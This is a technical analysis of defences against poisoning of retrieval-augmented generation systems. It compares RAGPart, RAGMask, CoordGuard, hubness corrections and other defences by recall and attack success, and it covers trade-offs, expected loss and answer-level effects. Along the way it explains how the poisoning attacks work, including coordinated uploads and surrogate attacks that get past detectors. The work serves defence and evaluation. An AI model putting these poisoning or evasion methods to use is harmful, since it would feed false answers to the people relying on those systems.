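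Averaging also affects the attack results, which the charts show as a fall in percentage points. On Natural Questions, HotFlip's success rate was 87% with Contriever but only 10% with GTE Large, and the average over the four retrievers was 44%. A defence can't lower a rate by more than its starting value, so even a perfect defence would score only 44 points on this chart. Its bar would be shorter than that of a mediocre defence tested against a stronger attack.

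HotFlip's low rates came partly from a limit on computation. One poisoned document could take up to an hour to make, so Pathmanathan and colleagues stopped the search after 30 rounds of token swaps. In a smaller test with Multilingual E5 on Natural Questions, they let it continue:

| Rounds | No defence | RAGPart, *c* = 1 | RAGPart, *c* = 3 | RAGMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 16% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
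| 60 | 78% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 100 | 90% | 2% | 0% | 2% |

The highest attack success rate against RAGMask was 6%, at 70 rounds. The defences therefore remain effective against a longer search, and the main results understate how much they reduce E5's exposure. But the poison in this test targeted the undefended retriever, so the results don't apply to an attacker who takes the defence into account.

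### The trade-off on FiQA

Each pair of figures so far comes from one setting of a defence. Pathmanathan and colleagues also varied the settings on FiQA, with AdvRAGgen as the attack. These are some of the operating points:

| Defence | Setting | Gold hit rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 95% |
| RAGMask, *m* = 10 | δ = 0.01 | 66% | 7% |
| | δ = 0.05 | 73% | 28% |
| | δ = 0.1 | 74% | 49% |
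| | δ = 0.5 | 74% | 57% |
| RAGMask, *m* = 25 | δ = 0.01 | 66% | 6% |
| | δ = 0.05 | 71% | 9% |
| | δ = 0.1 | 74% | 22% |
| RAGPart, *N* = 5 | *c* = 1 | 53% | 15% |
| | *c* = 3 | 60% | 14% |
| | *c* = 5 | 60% | 7% |
| RAGPart, *N* = 10 | *c* = 10 | 39% | 1% |
| RAGPart, *N* = 20 | *c* = 20 | 21% | 1% |

With ten-token masks, loosening RAGMask's threshold from 0.01 to 0.05 recovers 7 points of gold hit rate but raises the attack rate by 21 points. Loosening it again recovers only one more point and raises the attack rate by another 21.

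Longer masks improve the trade-off between attack rate and gold hit rate. At δ = 0.05, lengthening the mask from 10 to 25 tokens lowers the attack rate from 28% to 9% and the gold hit rate by 2 points. AdvRAGgen blends the query into the text, so masking a few tokens at a time may never lower the similarity enough to cross the threshold. A longer mask hides more of the borrowed wording at once.

When RAGPart splits documents into five fragments, averaging all five instead of using them singly raises the gold hit rate from 53% to 60% and lowers the attack success rate from 15% to 7%. Going from 5 to 10 fragments lowers the attack success rate by 6 points but also lowers the gold hit rate by 21. Going from 10 to 20 lowers the gold hit rate by another 18 points without reducing the attack success rate further.

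For each number of fragments *N*, RAGPart's attack rate is lowest when *c* = *N*. This setting produces only one combination and one list, so there is no vote and the protection comes from averaging alone. The condition that Pathmanathan and colleagues derived depends on outvoting the poisoned combinations, so it doesn't cover these settings.

#### Settings that do not match

These points are harder to compare than they look in the table, because the undefended gold hit rate doesn't fit the paper's other results. The tables of settings do not name the retriever, but their results for RAGPart with five fragments (gold hit rates of 53% and 60%, attack success rates of 15% and 14%) match those for Multilingual E5 in the main results, as does the undefended attack success rate of 95%. However, the undefended gold hit rate is 74% in the tables of settings and 79% for E5 in the main results. Depending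 on which is right, the setting with a 60% gold hit rate lowers that rate by 14 or 19 points.

The loosest RAGMask setting reveals a larger discrepancy. At δ = 0.5, the defence deletes a segment only if hiding it lowers the similarity by at least 0.5. The attack rate at this setting is 57% for all five mask lengths, which suggests that RAGMask deleted nothing at all. But in that case the ranking is the undefended one, and the attack rate should be 95%. (The gold hit rate does pass this check, since it is 74% both at the loosest setting and without a defence.)

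The RAGMask runs probably used a weaker attack or a shorter list of results, and started from 74% and 57%. If so, the setting with a 28% attack rate prevented half of the successful attacks instead of 70%. If RAGPart's runs started from 79% and 95%, as the match with the main results suggests, the two sets of points also don't belong on one chart.

The column headings in the main results also disagree about RAGMask's mask length, giving one token in the table of gold hit rates and ten in the table of attack rates. If both headings are correct, the tables describe different defences, and a hit rate from one can't be paired with an attack rate from the other to give an operating point. More likely "1" is a misprint for "10", because the main results for E5 on FiQA are a 67% gold hit rate and a 7% attack rate, and the ten-token setting with δ = 0.01 gives 66% and 7%. This is only a guess, since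 the paper gives no threshold for the main results. The mask length also determines the running time, because a 100-token document needs 100 extra passes through the encoder with one-token masks and ten with ten-token masks.

### False documents that are relevant anyway

Pathmanathan and colleagues designed both defences for documents that need a planted string to be retrieved. A document that says Berlin is the capital of France can be retrieved without one when someone asks what the capital of France is. The whole document is on topic, so RAGPart's averaging does not dilute it, and RAGMask would delete the same words from it as from a true document. They argue that no defence at the retrieval stage can catch such a document, because retrievers learn similarity of meaning and have no information about how the text will affect a model's output.

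Experiments by Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that retrievers are unlikely to separate wrong answers from correct ones, because their scores barely depend on whether a passage contains an answer at all. The original Contriever tended to score passages with the answer below otherwise similar passages without it. The team also built passages that lacked the answer but had several features that raise retrievers' scores, such as brevity and repetition of the name in the question. Even the best retrievers ranked a document with the answer above one of these passages less than 10% of the time.

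The low attack rates may not hold for poisoned documents that are on topic. The poisoned documents in these tests were random and mostly off-topic, and the defended success rate was 0–9% when the attacker added the query itself. PoisonedRAG also adds the question to its texts, but the rest of each text is a false passage about that question, so the text stays on topic even after a defence deletes or dilutes the question.

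Kim and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in GMTP, and add that an attacker who doesn't optimise a document can't be sure the system will retrieve it. That is only partly reassuring, because in Zou and colleagues' experiments 48% of the false passages reached the top five without being optimised for retrieval.

Retrieval-stage defences cannot help if they judge each document only by its similarity to the query, but not all of them work this way. GuardRAG compares the retrieved documents with one another, which gives it information that RAGPart and RAGMask lack. Pathmanathan and colleagues suggest training retrievers on harder examples of irrelevant documents. RAGuard's adversarial training takes this approach, but there is little evidence so far that it reduces the attack's success.

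## Comparing defences and choosing a setting

One setting of RAGMask had a gold hit rate of 73% and an attack success rate of 28%, and another had 66% and 7%. Neither is better on both measures, so choosing between them means deciding how much recall to give up for a lower attack success rate. Comparisons where one option is better on both measures don't require that decision, so it makes sense to settle them first.

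### Dominance and the frontier

Let *U* be a defence's utility on a clean collection, such as Recall@*k* or gold hit rate, and let *A* be its attack success rate. One operating point dominates another if

*U*₁ ≥ *U*₂ and *A*₁ ≤ *A*₂, with at least one of the two strictly better.

On FiQA, RAGPart had an attack success rate of 1% with both 10 and 20 fragments, but its gold hit rate was 39% with 10 fragments and 21% with 20, so 10 is the better setting.

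The two RAGMask settings above used ten-token masks, and settings with 25-token masks did better than both. One had 74% recall and 22% attack success, compared with 73% and 28%, and the other had 66% and 6%, compared with 66% and 7%. The second improvement is only one percentage point, or about five of 512 queries, which could easily be chance.

The frontier is the set of operating points that no other tested point dominates. Being on the frontier is a weak reason to choose a point. A system with no defence is usually on it because its utility is the highest, and a filter that discards every document is on it because its attack rate is zero.

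An operator can also mix two settings, by using the first for a random share *w* of queries and the second for the rest. Both measures are averages over queries, so the mixture has

*U* = *w*·*U*₁ + (1 − *w*)·*U*₂ and *A* = *w*·*A*₁ + (1 − *w*)·*A*₂

An operator can reach any point on the straight line between two settings, on average, by choosing between them at random for each question. Few operators would want to treat the same question differently at random, but the line is a useful minimum standard for any third setting.

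### Comparing at equal utility

Papers often report each defence at one setting, chosen by its authors. If one defence has the lower attack rate and the other has the higher recall, the results show where each team set its threshold, but not which method is better. A fairer comparison tunes both defences to the same utility and then compares their attack rates. *PRA-RAG* (2026) states this as an optimisation problem:

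minimise attack success rate, subject to accuracy ≥ θ

where the operator chooses the floor θ. The floor rules out defences that avoid attacks by refusing to answer. An operator with a firm limit on exposure can do the reverse, and compare utility at equal attack rates.

How two defences compare can depend on their settings. In *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, Li, Guo and Xu (2026) compared their filter, CoordGuard, with a rival defence, BiRD. The two performed similarly at their most protective settings, but at a clean accuracy of about 0.30, the attack rates were 27–30% for CoordGuard and 48% for BiRD.

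### Three defences against the Black-Hole Attack

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, studied what they call the Black-Hole Attack, which isn't aimed at any particular query. It adds vectors near the centres of clusters of stored vectors. Genuine vectors are rare there, so the added ones are often closer to a query than any genuine vector. In the April 2026 version of the paper, the attacker added 1% more vectors to collections of 100,000 each. With Contriever, the added vectors filled 81–94% of the top ten places.

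The attack exploits hubness, the tendency of a few vectors to be near neighbours of very many others. The team tested three existing corrections for hubness as defences. ZN standardises the numbers within each vector. CL2 subtracts the collection's average vector from every vector and then scales them all to the same length. noHub computes a new arrangement of the vectors on a sphere. Each cell below gives poison occupancy, then R@10:

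| Dataset | No defence | ZN | CL2 | noHub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 94% / 100% | 83% / 86% | 2% / 59% | 1% / 5% |
| MS MARCO | 81% / 100% | 65% / 90% | 12% / 77% | 14% / 11% |
| Natural Questions | 83% / 100% | 69% / 87% | 10% / 67% | 47% / 10% |

#### What R@10 counts here

R@10 in this study measures overlap with the top ten results of an exact search of the original vectors, not recall of gold documents, so exact search without a defence scores 100% by definition. The R@10 figures in the table must come from clean collections, because poison that fills 83% of the top ten places would limit R@10 to at most 17%.

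R@10 therefore measures how much a correction changes the ranking, not how much evidence it loses. If CL2 replaced an irrelevant passage with a gold one, R@10 would fall. Researchers developed these corrections to improve nearest-neighbour results, so some of the changes may be improvements. An R@10 of 5% is still a bad sign for noHub, because almost nothing of the original ranking is left, but measuring the loss of evidence would require a test with gold documents.

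The occupancies also don't determine CL2's attack success rate, which could be anywhere from 2% to 17% on HotpotQA (where the unrounded occupancy is 1.66%) and from 12% to 100% on MS MARCO.

#### Which correction is best

CL2 dominates noHub on MS MARCO and Natural Questions. On HotpotQA, noHub stays on the frontier because its occupancy is one percentage point lower than CL2's, but its R@10 is 53 points lower. Neither ZN nor CL2 dominates the other on any dataset. Li, Zhou and colleagues consider CL2 the best trade-off overall.

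A comparison at equal R@10 supports them. Suppose that an operator used CL2 for some queries, chosen at random, and no defence for the others, with the share set so that average R@10 equals ZN's:

| Dataset | R@10 of both | Occupancy with ZN | Occupancy with the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 86% | 83% | 62% |
| MS MARCO | 90% | 65% | 50% |
| Natural Questions | 87% | 69% | 56% |

The mixture needs CL2 for only 34–44% of queries and has lower occupancy than ZN on all three datasets. As a cautious alternative to CL2, ZN is therefore worse than using CL2 on some of the queries, at least when R@10 is the measure of utility.

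#### The wrong baseline

ZN lowers occupancy by 10 to 15 points in the April version of the paper. A later version uses much larger collections, in which the undefended occupancy is 77%, 55% and 53%, but the occupancy it gives for ZN is still 83%, 65% and 69%. The team probably reran the attack on the larger collections and kept the old results for the corrections. If so, the higher figures for ZN don't show that it helps the attacker, because the undefended baseline has to come from the same runs as the defended results.

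### A detector that works against one version of the attack

The later version of the paper also tests a detector. It uses a small sample of the stored vectors as test queries, counts how often each vector in the collection appears in their results, and deletes any vector that appears more than twice as often as the median. (The median leaves out vectors that never appear.)

The defence was tested against two versions of the attack. In the full-access version, the attacker has a copy of the stored vectors and can find their clusters directly. In the surrogate version, the attacker uses queries from other sources to estimate where to place the poison.

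| Dataset | R@10 with the detector | Occupancy, full access | Occupancy, surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 96% | 77% → 7% | 93% → 92% |
| MS MARCO | 95% | 55% → 2% | 39% → 17% |
| Natural Questions | 95% | 53% → 2% | 81% → 68% |

The detector removes most of the poison from the full-access attack and hardly changes the ranking. It makes almost no difference against the surrogate attack on HotpotQA, and little on Natural Questions. Li, Zhou and colleagues explain that the surrogate poison lies near users' queries, while the detector uses stored documents as test queries, and these lie elsewhere and so seldom retrieve the poison. Taking the test queries from real searches might help, but they don't report trying this.

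In the full-access results, the detector has lower occupancy and higher R@10 than CL2 on MS MARCO and Natural Questions, but the comparison is unreliable because the detector faced a weaker attack on larger collections. There are no results for CL2 against the surrogate attack, so CL2 could be the better choice there.

Changing the attack reversed the ranking of two other defences. SeCon-RAG flags vectors that are too close to a cluster's centre. TrustRAG divides each query's top ten into two groups and flags the denser one. On HotpotQA, SeCon-RAG flagged 98% of the poison from the full-access attack and TrustRAG flagged 74%. With the surrogate attack, SeCon-RAG flagged 14% and TrustRAG flagged 58%. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because SeCon-RAG checks the whole collection and TrustRAG only the retrieved vectors, but SeCon-RAG's fall of 84 points is too large for this difference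 to matter much.

Each attack therefore needs its own frontier. A defence is the better choice regardless of the attack only if it dominates on every frontier. Otherwise, the operator has to judge which attacks are likely.

### Scores that combine the two measures

A single score would make it easy to rank all the points on a frontier. Three obvious candidates are the difference *U* − *A*, the ratio *U* / *A*, and the harmonic mean of *U* and 1 − *A*. These are their values for some of the FiQA settings that Pathmanathan and colleagues tested:

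| Setting | Gold hit rate | Attack success rate | Difference | Ratio | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGMask, 10-token masks | 73% | 28% | 45 | 2.6 | 0.72 |
| | 66% | 7% | 59 | 9.4 | 0.77 |
| RAGMask, 25-token masks | 74% | 22% | 52 | 3.4 | 0.76 |
| | 71% | 9% | 62 | 7.9 | 0.80 |
| | 66% | 6% | 60 | 11 | 0.78 |
| RAGPart, 10 fragments | 39% | 1% | 38 | 39 | 0.56 |

The difference between gold hit rate and attack rate gives a point of each the same weight. In a real system that weighting would be right only by coincidence, because the two rates apply to different queries and a missed gold passage does different harm from a successful attack.

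RAGPart has by far the highest ratio, although at this setting the system finds a gold document for only 39% of queries. The ratio grows without limit as the attack rate approaches zero, so a filter that keeps 1% of the gold documents and blocks every attack would have a higher ratio than anything in the table. The ratio is also sensitive to rounding, because an attack rate printed as 1% could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, which would put RAGPart's ratio anywhere from 26 to 78.

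The harmonic mean penalises a very low value of either measure, which makes it the most sensible of the three. But it also sets an exchange rate, and one that changes from point to point. Near a given setting, one point of gold hit rate is worth

((1 − *A*) / *U*)²

points of attack rate. This is about 1 at the first setting in the table, 2 at the second and more than 6 for RAGPart. A weak retriever has a lower *U*, so the score gives more weight to its recall, for no reason connected to the operator's needs.

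All three scores rank a point above any point it dominates. They disagree about points where neither dominates the other, because the ranking then depends on the exchange rate between Recall@k and attack success rate, and nothing in the formulas justifies the rate each one uses.

### Expected loss

Expected loss requires the operator to state the exchange rate. Let *p* be the share of queries under attack. Let a clean query that retrieves no gold document cost 1, and let a successful attack cost *C*. The average loss per query is

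*L* = (1 − *p*)·(1 − *U*) + *p*·*C*·*A*

Moving RAGMask from 73% and 28% to 66% and 7% costs 7 points of gold hit rate on clean queries and saves 21 points of attack rate on attacked ones. It pays if 21·*p*·*C* > 7·(1 − *p*), which simplifies to

*p* > 1 / (1 + 3*C*)

If a successful attack is no worse than a missed document (*C* = 1), the stricter setting pays when more than 25% of queries are under attack. If it is ten times as bad, the threshold is about 3%. The same calculation for the 25-token settings, which are the better ones, gives:

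| Change in gold hit rate and attack rate | Pays if *C* = 1 and *p* is above | Pays if *C* = 10 and *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 74% and 22% → 71% and 9% | 19% | 2.3% |
| 71% and 9% → 66% and 6% | 63% | 14% |

With *C* = 10, the middle setting is the best of the three when between 2.3% and 14% of queries are under attack.

Few operators can estimate *p*, but they can assume a value and calculate how bad a successful attack must be to justify a stricter setting. If one query in a thousand is under attack, moving from the loosest of these settings to the middle one is worthwhile only if a successful attack is at least 230 times as bad as a missed document. That may be true of a medical system but is unlikely for a recipe search tool. The difference score gives the same ranking as expected loss when *p*·*C* = 1 − *p*, which at *C* = 1 means that half of all queries are under attack.

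The calculation makes several assumptions:

- Retrieving poison counts as a successful attack, even if the model then ignores it. If the model is misled only half the time, *C* should be half as large.
- Attacked queries have no cost for missing gold documents, because the experiment measured gold hit rate only on clean collections. A defence that restores displaced evidence is better than the formula suggests.
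- Every miss costs the same, and so does every successful attack.
- Real attacks succeed as often as the tested one, AdvRAGgen, and *p* stays the same when the operator changes the setting. An attacker who notices the defence may give up or try something else.

The last assumption is the least plausible, and changing *p* or *C* does not make it more so. An operator can still calculate the loss for several attacks and check whether the same setting gives the lowest loss each time.

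### Thresholds set on clean data

Operators rarely have examples of the attacks they will face, but they have plenty of ordinary queries and documents. Many defences therefore set their threshold on clean data alone. Suppose that a filter gives each query's results a suspicion score *s* and intervenes when *s* is above a threshold *t*. Then

false-alarm rate = share of clean queries with *s* > *t*

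miss rate = share of attacked queries with *s* ≤ *t*

Clean data can estimate only the first. The miss rate depends on the scores of attacked queries, and the attacker influences those.

CoordGuard has a version that makes the false-alarm rate explicit. It compares a new query's score with the scores of *n* clean queries and calculates

*p*-value = (1 + number of clean queries that score at least as high) / (*n* + 1)

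The filter intervenes if this value is at or below a chosen limit. With 500 clean queries and limits of 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%, it intervened on 5.4%, 9.6%, 20.6% and 30.8% of other clean queries, very close to the limits. Setting the limit gave much less certainty about how the filter would perform against attacks. With the limit at 5%, the attacker's answer appeared for 37% of exposed queries when the filter used its usual score and 49% when it used a simpler one. In another test, at a similarly strict threshold, an attack adapted to the score cut the filter's interventions on attacked queries from 33% to 13%, a drop the operator could not have predicted from the clean data.

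The loss of utility depends on what the filter removes when it intervenes, so the false-alarm rate doesn't measure it. Kumar and colleagues attribute RAGuard's loss of recall to false alarms, and note that the filter can flag genuine documents that are opinionated or unlike the rest, especially when a query is ambiguous or the sources disagree. Users particularly need more than one document for those queries.

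### Coordinated poison and ordinary uploads

A threshold is useful only if poisoned and genuine documents tend to have different scores. *GuardRAG* acknowledges that closely related genuine documents can make this difference less clear. Pathak and Sharma (2026) argue in *Coverage Is Not Containment* that no threshold is good enough for checks made when a document enters the collection.

#### The flat frontier

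One defence compares each new document with 5,570 sample queries and rejects it if it would rank highly for too many of them. Its threshold was set to reject 1% of harmless documents. This stops a document that matches every query, but not a group of documents that all match one query and few others. In a collection of 100,000 documents, ten such documents took an average of 9.96 of the top ten places for their target query.

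Pathak and Sharma then added two checks on documents that arrive together. One flags groups that are too similar to each other, and the other flags groups that match the same sample queries. At a false-alarm rate of 1% on genuine uploads about a single topic, the combined checks stopped the original attack completely, but an attacker who adapted to them still took 4.5 of the ten places.

The attacker kept 4.5 places at every achievable false-alarm rate up to 10%, and lost them only when the checks flagged every genuine topical upload. Accepting more false alarms within the practical range therefore gives an operator no extra protection.

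#### The proof and the evidence

To extend this beyond their own checks, Pathak and Sharma prove a limit for any check that uses only the embeddings of the uploaded documents and a set of sample queries:

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ TV(attack, genuine)

TV, the total variation distance between the two kinds of upload, is 0 if they are statistically identical and 1 if they never look alike. For example, with a distance of 0.05 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, no check of this type could catch more than 6% of attacks.

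The inequality is a standard result and holds for any two kinds of upload. The argument depends on the distance being close to zero, which Pathak and Sharma support with measurements and geometric reasoning but don't prove. They trained a classifier on many features of attack and genuine batches and measured its AUC, the probability that it scores a random attack above a random genuine batch. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing:

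| Genuine uploads used for comparison | AUC |
|---|---|
| Topical batches at their natural locations, including niche topics | 1.00 |
| Topical batches moved to the kind of location the attack uses | 0.46 |

Pathak and Sharma regard the second comparison as the fair one, because a genuine upload on a new niche topic could land in such a place. But they constructed those batches, and the classifier was perfect against all the natural batches. The classifier's result also makes the flat frontier weaker evidence of a general limit, because the frontier's false alarms came from real topical uploads, which a better check could apparently have told apart from the attack.

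How much the limit matters in practice depends on how common such niche uploads are, which the paper doesn't measure. On a mixed stream of genuine uploads, with a 1% false-alarm rate, the classifier caught 4.2% of attacks and flagged 3.8% of the moved batches. If it flagged no other genuine uploads, the moved batches made up about a quarter of the stream. If they made up only 1% of a real stream, a check could reject everything in those locations, catch nearly all of the tested attacks and still have a false-alarm rate of around 1%.

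A classifier that finds no difference using one set of features can't show that the distance is near zero, because another check might use information in the embeddings that those features leave out.

The coordinated attack also worked in other settings, keeping 7.8 places on a second collection and 7.6 to 9.3 with five different encoders. The figures depend heavily on the set-up. With BGE-large, the attack kept 4.5 places in the main experiment but 8.8 in the five-encoder test, which used rebuilt sample queries and thresholds. With E5-large, the check rejected 91% of single poisoned documents, but the coordinated attack still took 9.3 places. How well a check rejects single documents is therefore a poor guide to how well it handles groups.

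#### What the limit leaves open

The proof doesn't cover checks that use a document's source, its text or the searches that retrieve it. Pathak and Sharma built a detector that uses the searches. It flags recently added documents that dominate the results for one query but rarely appear for others. In a test with 300 attacks and 300 genuine uploads, it caught every attack with a false-alarm rate of 1%. They expect it to do worse when the target is a popular question, because ordinary searches would also retrieve the poisoned documents and make them look genuine.

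## What the two measures say about the final answer

Retrieval attack success rate and Recall@*k* measure what reaches the model, but users see only the answer. How closely retrieval results and answers are linked varies widely between systems. In the CoordGuard study, 94% of queries retrieved a poisoned passage and 55% received the attacker's answer. In He's thesis on building regulations, a single poisoned passage reached the model every time, but the attacker's value replaced the correct one in only 13% of answers.

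### Exposure and success given exposure

Every query is either exposed or unexposed, so the answer-level attack success rate has two parts:

answer-level ASR = *E*·*S* + (1 − *E*)·*B*

*E* is the share of queries that are exposed, which is the standard retrieval attack success rate. *S* is the share of exposed queries on which the model gives the attacker's answer, and *B* is the same share for unexposed queries.

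Li, Guo and Xu measured these quantities on Natural Questions. For each query, they generated three poisoned passages that support the same wrong answer, and they gave the five highest-ranked passages to a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Over four runs of 1,000 queries each, *E* was 0.941 and *S* was 0.576. Their product, 0.542, accounts for nearly all of the measured answer-level rate of 0.547. The remaining 0.005 corresponds to about 20 of the 236 unexposed queries, so *B* was roughly 8%.

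A model can give the attacker's answer without seeing a poisoned document because the attacker usually picks a plausible wrong answer. This was especially likely here, since the same model wrote the wrong answers and answered the questions. With no documents, it gave the attacker's answer to 13.8% of the exposed queries. Lu and colleagues remove this background rate by counting a success only if the model did not already adopt the target claim on the clean collection.

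Because *S* cannot exceed 1, the answer-level rate is at most *E* + (1 − *E*)·*B*. A low retrieval attack success rate therefore limits the damage for any model. If a defence cuts exposure to 7% and *B* is 8%, at most about 14% of queries get the attacker's answer, and about half of those would get it without an attack. A high retrieval attack success rate is much less informative about the final answer, since *S* can be anything from 0 to 1.

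Lower exposure can change *S*, but in one test it changed *S* only slightly. In their main experiment, Li, Guo and Xu added the poison directly to a pool of 50 candidates. When they put it in the searched collection instead, exposure fell from 94.1% to 76.6% and *S* fell from 57.6% to 51.3%. The lower exposure accounted for about two-thirds of the drop in *E*·*S*.

### How much each extra poisoned passage matters

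Queries that retrieve three poisoned passages may differ from those that retrieve one, so comparing the two groups can mislead. Li, Guo and Xu therefore kept the query and the clean evidence fixed and changed only the number of poisoned passages. The table gives the share of queries with the attacker's answer:

| Poisoned passages | No defence | CoordGuard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | |
| 1 | 48.4% | 21.3% |
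| 2 | 54.3% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 57.8% | 8.1% |

Without a defence, the first poisoned passage adds 42 percentage points and the next two together add only 9, so the standard rule reflects most of the danger for this system. If a filter removed two of three poisoned passages, the standard rate would not change, despite the modest benefit.

The standard retrieval rate would miss much more if the system had another defence after retrieval. RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG, which look for agreement between answers from separate passages, had attack rates of 22.8%, 51.9% and 59.1% on queries with one, two and three poisoned passages, though this comparison did not hold the queries fixed. Removing two of three poisoned passages could cut their attack rate by more than half. The same removal would raise CoordGuard's attack rate from about 8% to 21%, because it looks for groups and a single poisoned passage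 does not form one. The standard retrieval rate would not change in either case. Someone choosing a retrieval filter for either kind of system needs to know how many poisoned passages remain per query, or at least the poison occupancy.

The number of injected passages also mattered in He's thesis. With one, three or five per question, practically every answer cited at least one of them, so the standard retrieval rate was already at its ceiling. The attack success rate still rose, from 13% of individual answers to 16% and then 24%. Injected passages made up 22% of the cited references with one per question and 42% with five.

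### CoordGuard and the answers it changes

CoordGuard searches the retrieved passages for a group that is close to the query and whose members are close to one another:

1. It multiplies the similarity of each pair of passages by the lower of their two similarities to the query. A pair scores highly only if both passages are relevant.
2. It rescales these scores against the other pairs retrieved for the same query and links the pairs above a cutoff.
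3. It scores each linked group on internal similarity, relevance to the query and size.
4. It removes the highest-scoring group, either always or only when the score exceeds a threshold set on clean queries.

None of these steps checks whether a passage is true, so CoordGuard can also remove several genuine passages about one fact. With Contriever embeddings, the settings gave these results:

| Setting | Accuracy on clean queries | Attack success on exposed queries |
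|---|---|---|
| No defence | 32.8% | 57.6% |
| Threshold at the 95th percentile of clean scores | 33.0% | 44.4% |
| 90th percentile | 32.4% | 40.5% |
| 80th percentile | 31.5% | 33.1% |
| Strictest threshold that keeps accuracy above 30% | 30.2% | 26.7% |
| Always remove the group | 25.4% | 21.1% |

Tightening the threshold from the 95th percentile to the 30% accuracy floor lowers accuracy by 2.8 points and attack success by 17.7 points. Always removing the group lowers accuracy by another 4.8 points and attack success by only 5.6 more. With a different embedding model, e5, always removing the group gave an accuracy of 19.2% and an attack rate of 16.7%. Some of those remaining successes are probably the model's own mistakes, since its rate without documents was 13.8%. A newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, had similar attack rates, at 52.8% without a defence and 14.5% with this setting.

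*BiRD* (2026), which combines rankings from forward and backward retrieval, reports reductions in attack success of up to 87% in its own tests. When Li, Guo and Xu reran it against their attack, its most protective setting had an accuracy of 22.2% and an attack rate of 18.2%, so neither BiRD nor CoordGuard was better on both measures. At an equal accuracy of about 30%, CoordGuard had an attack rate of 27–30%, against 48% for BiRD. The attack used coordinated passages, which CoordGuard was built to find.

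When a defense prevents an attack, the system often still fails to answer the query correctly. With e5, CoordGuard lowered attack success on exposed queries by 41 points, but accuracy on them rose only from 15.8% to 20.0%. Of the queries for which the undefended model had given the attacker's answer, 21% got the correct answer with CoordGuard, 12% still got the attacker's, 61% got some other answer and 6% got none.

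The missing evidence explains part of this. When Li, Guo and Xu refilled the empty places with relevant passages from further down the ranking, the share of correct answers rose from 21% to 40%. That is close to a best case, because the lower ranks in this experiment could not contain poison. When they instead kept one passage from the suspicious group and refilled from a ranking that could contain poison, the attack rate rose back to about 45%.

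### When lost recall becomes lost accuracy

Accuracy, like attack success, can be split between queries where all the gold documents were retrieved and queries where some were missing. *Practical RAG Evaluation* (2025) reports accuracy separately for the first group.

*VELD-QA* (2026), a test of question answering over long documents with visual evidence, compares a model's accuracy on the top three retrieved pages with its accuracy on the gold pages alone. For the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra, the gap was 1.9–4.2 points when the top three included every gold page and 35–39 points when at least one was missing. Based on these figures, if a defence removed a gold page from the top three for another 10% of queries, accuracy would fall by a little over 3 points, assuming those queries resemble the ones where retrieval already failed.

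Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro fell 25.9 and 19.9 points short even when given every gold page. In 87% of these errors, they cited the correct page but took the wrong value from it. Recall would be a poor guide to accuracy for these models, since most of their loss occurred after successful retrieval.

Losing a gold document matters less if another document contains the same fact. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) reports on 48 questions whose supporting fact also appeared on a second page. For about half of them, the top five results included both pages. A filter could remove the gold page from those results without removing the fact.

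Of the clean Natural Questions queries on which CoordGuard lowered accuracy, 80% depended on a single source, and the group it removed contained the only supporting passages. Near-duplicates accounted for just 1%, so removing duplicates before the filter runs would recover almost none of the loss. The loss was only 1.6 points on HotpotQA, compared with 13.6 on Natural Questions, which Li, Guo and Xu attribute to differences in how the genuine evidence clusters.

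The model's own knowledge also softens the effect of lost evidence. Qwen2.5-7B answered 15.5% of the Natural Questions queries correctly without any documents and 32.8% with ordinary retrieval, a gain of about 17 points. Always removing the suspicious group reduced accuracy to 19.2%, a loss of 13.6 points and nearly four-fifths of the benefit of retrieval.

If "recall" means overlap with an exact vector search, it can fall sharply without harming the final answer. Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis (2026) found in *ANN Search* that answer quality hardly changed as this overlap fell to 0.4, because the replacement passages were almost as close to the query. CL2, the correction for the Black-Hole Attack, kept 59–77% of the original top ten, so it may lose fewer correct answers than that figure suggests. But CL2 changes the ranking in a different way, so only testing the answers would show whether it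 does.

Higher recall does not guarantee better answers. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that increasing *k* retrieved the answer more often without a matching improvement in answer quality. *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* (2025) found that nDCG and MRR predict accuracy poorly, partly because they ignore the harm from distracting passages. Retrieval measures that count individual facts instead of documents seem to do better. *Beyond Relevance* (2026) found that they reliably predict the quality of generated answers, though less so in pipelines that search repeatedly.

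### Attacks prevented and attacks introduced

A defence can also make the attacker's answer appear where it did not before. To check for this, Dahal and Xiong saved four answers to each query, from clean and poisoned collections with and without the defence. This is the earlier four-way comparison applied to answers instead of search results. They kept the query, the attacker's target, the model and the decoding method the same for all four answers.

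They tested three defences with Llama-3-8B. KeywordAgg, adapted from RobustRAG, combines keywords from answers to separate passages. TrustRAG filters the passages and then resolves conflicts between the rest and the model's own knowledge. The third is the instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence. These are adapted versions, so the results may not match those of the original systems. The table gives the number of answers out of 100 that contained the attacker's target, for HotpotQA with one poisoned passage:

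| Defence | Undefended | Prevented | Introduced | Defended | Clean collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KeywordAgg | 60 | 15 | 15 | 60 | 17 → 7 |
| Cautious instruction | 60 | 7 | 19 | 72 | 17 → 4 |
| TrustRAG | 60 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 17 → 29 |

By this count, TrustRAG stopped 20 attacks, but another 20 that had initially failed succeeded with it in place, so it had no net effect. An evaluation restricted to attacks that initially worked would leave out the second group and show TrustRAG stopping a third of the attacks. The bypass rate that Zhang and colleagues report for *InceptionRAG* is restricted in this way.

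Comparing poisoned with clean results doesn't solve this by itself. Without TrustRAG, poisoning raised the count from 17 to 60, an increase of 43. With TrustRAG, it raised the count from 29 to 60, an increase of 31. The second increase is smaller by 12 only because TrustRAG made the target more common on the clean collection. Dahal and Xiong therefore advise reading the difference between poisoned and clean results alongside the counts it comes from.

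### Mentioning a false answer and endorsing it

All of these counts use string matching to check whether the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the response. A response that quotes that answer in order to reject it therefore counts as a successful attack.

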